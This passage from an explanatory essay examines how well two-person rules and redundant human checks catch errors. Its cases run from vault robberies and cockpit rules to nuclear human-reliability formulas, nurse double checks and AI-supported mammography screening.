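3p² − 2p³ − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

If three people vote independently and each passes an action with probability p, a majority passes it less often than one person would when p is below one half, and more often when p is above it. A majority vote therefore improves on one person only if each voter passes fewer than half of the wrong actions and more than half of the right ones. If a convincing false report led each person to pass a wrong action 60% of the time, at least two of the three would pass it 64.8% of the time.

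The choice between two of two and two of three depends on the harm from each error. Out of 100 wrong actions, the stricter rule stops about two more. Out of 100 right ones, it blocks about nine more. With q again as the share of wrong requests, H the harm from a wrong action and D the harm from blocking a right one, two of two is better if

0.018 × q × H > 0.09025 × (1 − q) × D.

H has to be about 500 times D if one request in 100 is wrong, but only about five times D if half are wrong.

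The site can save the third person's time by asking two people first and calling the third only if those two disagree, which happens for 9.5% of right actions and 18% of wrong ones.

Voting rules can also be nested, as they are for missile launches. Suppose there are five crews, each crew's vote needs both of its officers, and any two crews can authorize a launch. At the invented error rates above, each crew passes 1% of wrong orders and 90.25% of right ones. Requiring votes from at least two of the five crews then passes about 0.1% of wrong orders and 99.96% of right ones. Both figures are much better than a single person's, but they would no longer hold if all five crews received the same convincing false order.

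### When robbers control both people

The insider in the Brink's-Mat robbery could not open the vault himself, because each of two guards knew only part of the combination. According to Pedersen, he got round this by giving the robbers a key to the front door, details of the alarm system and the identities of the two guards, whom they then threatened.

On the night of December 19, 2004, robbers targeting the Northern Bank in Belfast took over the homes of Chris Ward, a bank official, and his supervisor, Kevin McMullan. They held Ward's family, kidnapped McMullan's wife and told the two men to help with a robbery the next day. Both men went to work as usual with their vault keys. After their colleagues left at 6 p.m., they let the robbers in, and the gang took £26.5 million over two hours. Police later arrested Ward on suspicion of conspiring with the robbers, but a court found him not guilty.

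The two key holders followed the vault procedure. If it had also required a signature from someone else at the branch, the robbers would probably have threatened that person's family too. A third confirmation from a distant control centre, like the outside vote a missile crew needs, would have been harder to obtain. But it would have helped only if staff there had reason to doubt a request from two familiar colleagues. A request to open the vault after closing time might have given them that reason.

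A time lock that keeps a vault shut until morning takes the decision away from the key holders. But if the vault is still open at closing time, robbers can order the staff not to set the lock. A duress code, which seems to work normally but silently calls the police, leaves the decision with a person whose family is in danger and who may reasonably choose not to use it.

Organisations can also make key holders harder to find by keeping their names off rosters that other staff can read and by changing the pairs unpredictably. Key holders are harder to conceal when there are more of them. Two key holders form one pair, three form three possible pairs, and five form ten. Robbers could seize any of these pairs, or the two people in it could agree to steal together. A site that adds a third person to cover absences should weigh these added risks against the improvement in availability from 81%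 to 97.2% in the table above.

### The cockpit after Germanwings

The two-person cockpit rule adopted after the 2015 Germanwings crash was weaker than the arrangements for missiles and vaults. The pilot who stayed at the controls could still crash the aircraft without anyone's agreement, and the crew member standing in for the absent pilot could only try to intervene.

A true two-key arrangement would make little sense in a cockpit. A pilot who needed a colleague's agreement for every change of altitude could not avoid another aircraft in time, and if one pilot collapsed, the other could not land. Because each pilot must be able to act alone, a second person in the cockpit can offer only limited protection against a pilot who means harm.

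The rule also weakened the protection provided by cockpit doors, which airlines had strengthened after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to keep hijackers out. Having a crew member change places with a pilot can keep the door open for longer, and it gives more people a reason to enter the cockpit. It is difficult to measure whether this reduces safety more than the witness improves it, because both hijackings and deliberate crashes by pilots are extremely rare.

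After the European regulator moved to let each airline decide, Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines announced in April 2017 that they would drop the rule requiring two people in the cockpit. On their flights a pilot could again be alone behind a locked door, as the Germanwings co-pilot had been. That makes the airlines more dependent on medical checks and on pilots reporting their own illnesses, though the Germanwings co-pilot had hidden his from his employer.

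## Keeping the two checks independent

Even when two people actually take part in a critical action, the second may miss what the first missed. The second check becomes less valuable as dependence increases, where dependence is the degree to which a miss by one checker makes a miss by the other more likely.

### Why miss rates rarely multiply

Most pairs fall in between. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann gave formulas for these cases in the THERP handbook (NUREG/CR-1278), which they wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Engineers use the handbook to estimate the risk of human error in nuclear plants. Yang and Park (2026) list all five in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. In the table, N is the share of errors the second checker would miss when working independently.

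| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate once the first has missed | If N = 0.1 | Both miss, if the first misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

All five follow one formula, a + (1 − a)N, where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The result is the same as if the second checker repeated the first one's miss in a fraction a of cases, regardless of skill, and checked normally in the rest.

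A more skilled second checker may therefore add very little. If training cuts N from 10% to 1%, joint misses fall from 1% to 0.1% when the checkers are independent, but only from 5.5% to 5.05% under high dependence. Reducing dependence from high to low, without any training, would cut joint misses from 5.5% to 1.45%.

The earlier estimate that two reviewers in the control room would let through 0.08 harmful actions a day assumed that their decisions were independent. Under high dependence, two reviewers who each approve 20% of harmful actions would let through 0.24 a day, or about one every four days.

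These formulas are rough. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for the values of a and recommended revising them as data came in, but engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated new values from the errors of students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. For eight example pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rested on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions, so the results are weak evidence about a second checker.

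An organisation with records of its own can make a similar estimate. If the second checker misses a share M of the errors that the first has missed, then

a = (M − N)/(1 − N).

Suppose the second checker normally misses 10% of errors but missed 8 of the 20 that got past the first checker. M is then 40% and a is about 33%, between moderate and high.

Adding checkers helps less than multiplying their individual miss rates suggests. SPAR-H, a later method that adapts the THERP formulas, has a rule for checkers who look over an operator's shoulder. The analyst must assume at least moderate dependence for the third error in a row and at least high dependence for the fourth, unless they can justify less. Suppose three people check an operator's work and each misses 10% of errors. If they were independent, 0.1% of the operator's errors would get past all three. If only the first checker is independent,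 and the rule's minimums apply to the second (moderate) and third (high), about 1.3% would get past all three (10% × 22.9% × 55%).

Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, trace dependence to a mistaken view of the situation that carries over from one action to the next. By their reasoning, whether a second person catches an error depends partly on why the first person made it. If an operator means to open valve 14 but types 41, a colleague who knows the plan has a good chance of catching the slip. But an operator who mistakenly believes that the repair crew has gone home may pass that belief on to the colleague. Only new information strong enough to change their minds, such as a radio call from the crew beside the pipe, will break the dependence. Whaley and Kelly warn that a different crew or a long interval does not guarantee independence, because a whole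 organisation can share a wrong belief.

### When the second person knows the first answer

In an independent check, the second person reaches an answer without being told the first person's, while in a primed check they already know what to expect. Dietlind Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin, compared these methods in two experiments published in 2022. Participants handled three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant, including quality control, which some did alone and others did as the first or second member of a team.

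*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports that both team members worked as hard as people working alone when the second couldn't see the first's ratings (a "blinded" check). When the second person could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner, they checked much less, missed more defects, and didn't put the saved effort into their other work. Yet in both experiments the two team members together found more defects than a person working alone, even when the second could see the first's ratings.

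Cymek then gave participants a task with nothing else to distract them. They searched 320 blurry images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, which appeared in 10% of the images. A team scored a hit if either member marked the letter. This rule is comparable to two-person confirmation, where either person can stop an action by refusing.

In the blinded version, the team members' computers were not connected, so neither person could influence the other. People working alone found 40% of the letters and teams found 71%. Two people who each independently found 40% would together find about 64%. The teams did better than that because their members happened to score somewhat higher individually than the people working alone. Two independent people with the members' own rates would have found about 73%. The small shortfall may be chance, but some letters were probably harder for everyone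 to see, and hiding the first answer can't remove that kind of dependence.

In the unblinded version, Cymek showed the second inspectors marks from an invented partner who had found every letter in the first three-quarters of the session and none in the last quarter. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. In the last quarter they found an average of 3.05 of the nine letters, compared with 3.21 for people working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Teams found 67% of the letters in that quarter, almost as many as the blinded teams. So seeing a colleague's answer did much less harm here than in the chemical plant. Cymek suggests that the heavier workload in the plant may have made people more willing to rely on their partner, though the two tasks also differed in other ways.

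A larger experiment supports keeping checkers apart. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to identify misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Interruptions made no measurable difference.

On balance, the designer should hide the first answer wherever practical. In the control room, the second operator needs to see the exact command but not the first operator's verdict or notes. The software can collect the two decisions separately and reveal them only when both are in. It can also require each operator to enter a fact they would have to look up, such as the current pressure in the pipe. This takes longer than clicking "approve" and will produce more disagreements that somebody has to settle, but that seems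 justified for the short list of actions that could kill someone.

### When two people share the responsibility

Even a person who doesn't know the first answer may try less hard because somebody else is also checking, which psychologists call social loafing. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, measured this with 36 participants who supervised an automated process while doing two other tasks. The automation made 144 decisions, and participants could verify each one by opening the raw data. Half of them worked alone. The researchers told the other half that a partner was watching the same process at the same time and that only the team's result would count.

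People working alone fully verified 112 decisions on average, while those with a partner each verified 85. Together, partners covered 125 different decisions, not significantly more than one person alone. If both had kept up the solo rate and picked decisions at random, they would have covered about 137.

The automation in that experiment never failed, so the results showed only how often people checked. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) also measured how many failures people caught. People who shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and as teams they did no better than one person. People who shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and as teams they found more.

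The remedy therefore takes little effort, at least in a laboratory. Each person should know that someone will review their individual record as well as the pair's. In the control room, the software already stores both names with each approval. It could also store what each person examined and whether they caught the error, and a supervisor could go through the results with them.

It is less clear when loafing happens. The blinded inspectors in Cymek's 2024 experiment also knew that only the team's result would count, yet they didn't slacken. Neither did the blinded teams in the chemical plant in 2022, who had two other tasks to do, so workload alone can't explain the difference. Timing may explain it. In the 2016 and 2018 experiments both people monitored the process at the same time, whereas in 2022 and 2024 one finished a batch before the other started it. People may feel more responsible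 for a batch they work through alone than for a screen they watch alongside a colleague. Nobody seems to have tested this by changing only the timing.

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside health care, including aviation, chemical manufacturing and proofreading, and reported that none had found two people better than one at detecting errors. But there were only nine studies, mostly of fair quality, and teams in Cymek's later 2024 study did much better than individuals. The safest conclusion is that a second person can help a great deal but often doesn't.

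Loafing can also be hard to see. *Lean back or lean in?* describes a 2023 experiment in which 42 students inspected circuit boards, half of them working alone and half checking boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first. The robot's marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while students working with the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent the same time searching, uncovered nearly all of each board and said they had tried hard, so the students with the robot seem to have looked without paying full attention.

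Shared responsibility may not be the only cause of this result, because the students could also see the robot's marks. Either way, a manager who measured only how long each check took would have noticed nothing wrong.

Checks at real sites weaken in a similar way. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, describe their firm's review of a British nuclear operator, where two-person checks had become habitual. Staff gave them little attention and assumed that someone else would spot any errors. Some were also reluctant to challenge a colleague who outranked them. Blinding and feedback don't fully solve this reluctance, but it helps if the junior person records an answer before the senior one speaks.

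### When both people trust the same source

Two people who work hard and separately can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading information. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka compared 48 students who flew a simulated aircraft alone with 48 two-person crews. A computer aid prompted them to respond to gauges and waypoints. It missed six events that needed a response and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their instruments were always right.

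On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number. Telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions, or adding the word "Verify" to each one, also made no significant difference. Only an explanation of automation bias helped. Participants who received it followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

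The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, so they may not have watched the instruments closely. Still, showing both people the correct information throughout was not enough. To get the second person to use a different source, a designer may have to hide the machine's advice until that person has read the instrument.

Citibank made a much more expensive mistake of this kind in August 2020. While handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the principal. Judge Jesse Furman described the mistake in his 2021 opinion, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

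The bank required three people to approve the payment. One entered it, another checked it and a senior manager gave the final approval. To send the interest, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and direct the principal to an internal account so it never left the bank. According to the software's manual, this required filling in three fields. The person who entered the payment filled in only the one labelled "principal", and all three believed this was enough. The checker told the manager by email that the principal was going to the internal account, so the manager's check was also primed.

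The software warned that money was about to leave the bank but didn't show the amount. The warning looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave. Staff discovered the error the next day. Judge Furman ruled that lenders who had refused to return about $500 million could keep it, but an appeals court overturned his decision in 2022.

Three careful people at Citibank who shared the same wrong belief about the software would still have approved the payment, and adding a fourth with that belief wouldn't have helped. Someone who didn't know how the software worked could have caught the error by comparing the total about to leave the bank with the interest due, because the total was more than 100 times too large.

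Watson and Sides recommend separating independent checks by time and distance and having them use different sources of information. Using different sources is probably the most valuable of these. In the control room, the first operator might look at the list of work permits to see whether anyone is on the pipe. If the second operator looks at the same list, both will miss a crew that forgot to sign in, but a call to the crew leader would reveal it. The designer should ask what the first person could be wrong about and give the second person evidence that would look different in that case.

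### Satellites and radar

The United States applies this principle to missile warning, where it is called dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars later detect radio waves reflected off the missile. Officers look for agreement between the two before they have high confidence in an attack. Reflected sunlight might cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor, and a fault might cause one in a radar, but the same cause is unlikely to affect both.

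On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defence command, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon all showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. The screens at all three command centres drew on the same computer system, so their agreement amounted to only one piece of evidence. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no launches. They concluded within minutes that the alarm was false, but fighter aircraft had already taken off.

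In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused two more false alarms. It replaced zeros with 2s in messages about the number of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers made no sense, the displays at different command centres didn't match, and again the sensors had detected nothing.

Separate sensors therefore protected against a fault downstream, but only because people checked the sensors themselves. If the officers had judged the alarms from the displays alone, the independence of the satellites and radars would not have helped. The same problem could arise in the control room if two instruments on the pipe send their readings through one computer and both operators look only at that computer's summary.

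Waiting for a second sensor leaves less time to respond, because radar detects the missile several minutes after the satellite does. Requiring agreement also raises the chance of missing a real attack. If the satellites detected 99% of attacks and the radars 95%, and they failed independently, a rule requiring both would catch only about 94%. Officers can reduce both problems by taking reversible steps on the first signal, such as calling a conference, and requiring agreement only for steps they can't take back.

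### Sagan's argument against redundancy

The political scientist Scott Sagan, who examined the false alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), argues that adding backups can make a dangerous system less safe. He gives three main reasons in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004).

An added component can itself cause a failure. Engineers added a metal plate to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as an extra safety measure, and in 1966 it broke loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt. Adding guards at a nuclear site carries a similar risk, because any of them could be a thief. If one guard in 1,000 is disloyal, the chance of having at least one disloyal guard rises from 0.1% with one guard to about 1% with ten.

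Sagan's second reason is that people who know they have backup may do less, as in the Berlin experiments. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey describe one of Sagan's examples, in which each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Crews of two or three do better than one operator, but larger crews do progressively worse. Invented numbers can reproduce this pattern. Suppose one operator catches 90% of errors, each added person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, and the operators err independently. One operator then misses 10% of errors, a crew of two misses 6.3%, three 6.4%, four 9.2% and five 16.8%.

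Third, an organisation that feels safer may take more risk. A plant manager who trusts the second signature might shorten the maintenance shutdown or stop physically locking the valve while crews work.

Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, are more optimistic. They point out that staff there constantly watch and correct one another, and that serious accidents are rare. The low accident rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because these organisations also train intensively, which makes it hard to tell how many accidents the overlapping checks prevented.

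Sagan's argument counts mostly against large crews and careless duplication. His loafing example supports using two people rather than one. His point about disloyal guards applies mainly where each guard can do harm alone, whereas under a two-person rule a thief needs an accomplice or has to deceive a colleague.

The THERP formula can be used to estimate how much two people can loaf before they do no better than one person working alone. Suppose one person alone misses 10% of errors. If the members of a pair err independently, the pair does better than that until each member misses about 32%. The limit falls to 27% under moderate dependence and 17% under high dependence. A pair who read the same screen, know each other's answers and expect no feedback could plausibly loaf enough to lose their advantage over one person, while a pair with separate evidence probably would not.

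An organisation may relax its other precautions after adding a second check, and improving the two checks won't prevent this. So when the control room introduces a second signature for valve 14, it should write down the protections the valve already has, such as the physical lock, and require two people to agree before anyone removes one.

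## What a second checker catches in hospitals and cancer screening

In many hospitals, two nurses must check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the practice to American hospitals in the 1960s, which borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering without testing whether it reduced errors on the ward. Many European breast screening programmes also have two radiologists read every mammogram. Researchers have studied both kinds of check in large numbers of real cases.

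### Double checks in a children's hospital

Johanna Westbrook of Macquarie University led a study of double checks at a children's hospital in Sydney. Over 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the doses with the patients' charts to find errors.

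Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses. A second nurse took part in nearly all of these checks, but only 36 (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was primed, meaning one nurse gave the other information such as the name of the drug. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. The policy described independent checking at length and included a flow chart, so vague instructions probably weren't the reason so few checks were independent.

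Nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses when they double-checked and 71 when they didn't. The figures are high because the researchers counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, however minor, except timing errors. After they adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check. But the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

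The study therefore makes a large benefit from primed checks unlikely, but it can't exclude a modest one. Only 231 doses lacked a full double check, and nurses may have skipped the check mostly when a dose was easy, which would hide some of its benefit. The researchers could not judge whether independent checks work because there were only 36 of them.

The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, not counting the time it took to find that nurse. In *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) put the total for the 340-bed hospital at about 133 nursing hours a day, or nearly 17 eight-hour shifts.

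### Why voluntary checks went with fewer errors

For the other 1,577 doses, which included vitamins, skin creams and oral antibiotics, nurses could choose to ask for a second check, and they did so for 416. Doses with a voluntary check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for doses without one, and their adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower.

Independence cannot explain this result, because only seven of the voluntary checks were independent. Perhaps nurses ask for help when something about a dose seems wrong, so the second nurse has a question to answer rather than a routine to complete. Consistent with this, nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, and most of the improvement was in dose errors, which fell from 29.0 to 17.3 per 100 doses.

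But the nurses who asked for a check may have been more careful in general. They were less likely to be multitasking, for example. The researchers could adjust for multitasking and experience but not for conscientiousness. The uncertainty ranges for compulsory and voluntary checks also overlap so much that both may be equally effective.

Westbrook concludes that nurses should decide for themselves when to ask for a second check. Her study gives a reason to test that policy but doesn't show that it works. A nurse who is confident but mistaken won't ask, just as the officer in Hawaii saw no reason to consult a colleague.

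### A randomised trial with planted errors

In March 2026 Westbrook's team published a randomised trial of the independent checks that had been rare on the wards. They recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and paired them for 41 two-hour simulated sessions. Every pair gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. The researchers planted errors that gave the nurses 640 chances to detect one across 1,160 doses.

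Nurses found 66.3% of errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double checks. The double checks took about five minutes longer per set of medicines. Out of every 100 errors, the second nurse caught about 11 more, and about 22 got past both nurses.

Two nurses checking independently should do much better than this. If each misses 33.7% of errors, both should miss about 11.4% (0.337 × 0.337), so together they should find 88.6%. The table repeats the calculation for nurses with different amounts of experience.

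| Nurses | Found with single checks | Expected from two independent nurses | Found with independent double checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |

The expected figures assume that nurses try equally hard alone and in pairs, that all errors are equally hard to spot, that an error counts as caught if either nurse notices it, and that there is zero dependence. The overall result corresponds to an *a* of about 49% in the previous section's dependence formula, almost exactly what the THERP handbook calls high dependence.

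Social loafing was part of the reason for the shortfall. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. But the same shortfall could occur without any loafing if some errors are harder to spot than others. If nobody can spot 20% of the errors, and each nurse independently misses 17% of the rest, one nurse finds 66.4% and two find 77.7%, almost exactly as in the trial. Feedback might reduce loafing, but catching errors that nobody can spot takes a different kind of evidence, such as a barcode scan.

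Only the experienced nurses clearly benefited from double checks. The fall from 73% to 67% among the less experienced was small enough to be due to chance, and a trial of 82 nurses is too small to reveal much about subgroups. This evidence is too weak to justify exempting junior nurses from double checks, but a hospital could reasonably tell them that their own check matters even when a colleague will check after them.

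Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. This presumably refers to each nurse's own detection rate, since the pairs found more errors overall. She also reports that most participants considered independent checks unworkable on a busy ward, which fits the 1% rate of independent checking she had observed in Sydney.

### The dispute over double-checking medicines

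Before the trial, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and rated three of them as good. Of those three, one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double checks reduce errors.

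The American Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) argued in its 2019 statement *Independent Double Checks* that such checks are worth the effort if hospitals use them selectively. It cited studies in which they caught up to 95% of errors, and calculated that catching 95% would reduce an error rate from 10% to 0.5%. Westbrook's team replied in 2021 that the evidence did not support ISMP's position.

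The 95% figure comes from pharmacy staff checking prescriptions and orders, not from nurses at the bedside. Other studies in the same statement found much lower rates. In one simulation, second nurses using a checklist caught only 15% of wrong-patient errors, but they caught 80% when the checklist specifically prompted them to verify the patient's identity. Telling the second checker exactly what to compare may therefore matter as much as having a second checker.

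ISMP also cites *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), in which 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treated a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The scenario included a vial of the wrong drug and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. Every pair in the double-check group caught the wrong vial, compared with 54% in the single-check group. But only 7 of 21 double-check pairs caught the wrong dose, compared with 2 of 22 single-check pairs.

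A nurse can notice a wrong vial by reading the label, but noticing a wrong dose requires repeating the calculation, so a second person who only looks at the syringe won't catch it. In some pairs that were double-checking, the second nurse wrongly reassured or hurried a colleague who had raised a valid concern, which made the error less likely to be stopped.

ISMP and its critics disagree more about the strength of the evidence than about practice. ISMP opposes using double checks for every high-risk medicine or every child, and prefers barcode scanning for confirming the right drug and patient. It would keep manual checks for tasks such as programming an infusion pump, where a mistake can be dangerous and a scanner may miss it. It also warns that a second person often misses errors caused by the surroundings, such as a confusing label. This selective approach is sensible, but no trial has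 yet shown that it reduces harm to patients.

Westbrook cites a 2024 study of an American children's intensive-care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 patients. This is encouraging, but deaths from medication errors are rare, so a study of this size could miss a small increase in them.

Fylan and colleagues plan a feasibility study that will make single checks the default in six services at three English hospital trusts. New or temporary staff will be encouraged to ask a colleague about a specific point, such as a difficult calculation. The study will compare each service before and after the change, to prepare for a randomised trial. It excludes cancer services, which have their own checking procedures.

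Hospitals use a second nurse to catch errors, but also to deter staff from stealing opioids and other controlled drugs. Error rates alone are therefore not always enough to decide whether to keep a double check, and a hospital should identify a check's purpose before removing it.

### Two radiologists for every mammogram

Radiologists find cancer in very few of the women they screen with mammograms, about five per 1,000 in southern Sweden. A missed cancer may grow until it causes symptoms, while a false alarm brings a healthy woman back for more tests and possibly a biopsy. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each examination, and programmes often refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

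*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a combined analysis of earlier studies in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Finding one extra cancer therefore takes about 2,270 second readings, or about 45 hours of a radiologist's time at the paper's assumed rate of 50 examinations an hour. Many people would consider this worthwhile for a cancer found early, but many countries have too few breast radiologists to do it comfortably.

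The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could direct second readings to the women most likely to benefit from them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening supported by an AI system called Transpara.

For women in the AI group, the trial worked as follows:

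1. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 before a radiologist read it.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Two read those with a score of 10.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images first and only then turned on the software's marks around suspicious areas.
4. The software flagged the riskiest 1% or so as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.
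5. If the software failed to produce a score, the examination received standard double reading.

A radiologist always made the final decision. Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a reading session to decide which group's examinations to read. In both groups, the second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as was normal in the region, so the trial did not test fully independent double reading.

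Lång and colleagues broke down the results for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of the examinations received two readers because of their scores, and these contained 85% of the cancers found. Having a second radiologist read the lowest-scoring examinations would have taken about 600 hours, and the first radiologist had found only six cancers in them. The table can't show how many cancers the first radiologist missed, so the researchers also had to follow the women after screening.

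The control room could likewise require a second person only for the riskiest commands on its list and any the software failed to score. The site would then have to check the outcomes of commands that only one person confirmed.

### What the trial found

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported results for all the women:

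| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Recalls that were false alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. At 50 examinations an hour, they saved about 970 hours.

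The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a reduction of 12%. The uncertainty ranged from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so AI-supported screening met that limit, but they could not show that it reduced interval cancers.

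Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, but this difference may overstate the benefit. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers, yet there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding some of them early may spare women harsher treatment later, but others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, but 33 of the extra cancers were invasive cancers of the lowest grade. Later screening rounds should make the benefit clearer.

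MASAI compared two whole systems, so it doesn't show that the second radiologist was useless. The AI group went without most second readings, but its radiologists got risk scores and marks on suspicious areas from the software. For most women, the software in effect replaced one imperfect second checker with another. A third group with AI and two radiologists for everyone might have found still more cancers.

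The software scored images without a radiologist's opinion, but its score could influence the radiologist's reading. Lång and colleagues intended this, expecting radiologists to be less inclined to raise false alarms when they knew the risk was low, or to dismiss a suspicious area when they knew it was high. They also warned that radiologists might come to rely on the software too much. Radiologists in the trial did not follow it blindly, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women it flagged as extra high risk. It is harder to know whether they would catch a cancer in an image with a score of 2, because such cases are rare.

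The results also suggest a limit to what extra readers can do. If double reading caught 73.8% of cancers and the second reader contributed 0.44 per 1,000 women, one radiologist alone would have caught about 67%. Two independent radiologists with that rate should catch about 89%. This estimate combines figures from different studies, but the gap between 89% and 73.8% is large. Part of it probably arises because the second reader knows the first reader's result. Much of the rest comes from cancers that nobody could have seen on the image, so a third or fourth radiologist would miss them too. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20% to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

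### When the software and the radiologist disagree

A programme can use software as the second reader instead of choosing who gets one. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, published in March 2026, reports a test of this on past examinations of 50,000 women from two English screening centres. The researchers already knew which women had later developed cancer. A case went to human arbitration if the software disagreed with the first radiologist or if the original two readers had disagreed. Twenty-two readers reviewed 8,732 such cases.

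After arbitration, a radiologist and the software together did about as well as two radiologists and saved work. The arbitrators overruled many of the software's false alarms, but they also dismissed some correct warnings about cancers that doctors found only later. The value of a second opinion depends on how disagreements are settled, and an arbitrator who sees no reason for a warning will tend to reject it. The arbitrators might have accepted more of the software's warnings if it had shown what made an image suspicious.

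Evidence from other countries also favours AI support, but less strongly than MASAI's results. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women in routine screening, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The study was not randomised, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with 1.03 million examinations and found almost no difference in cancers detected or women recalled. On this evidence, a programme that introduces AI should expect to save radiologists' time but should not count on finding more cancers.

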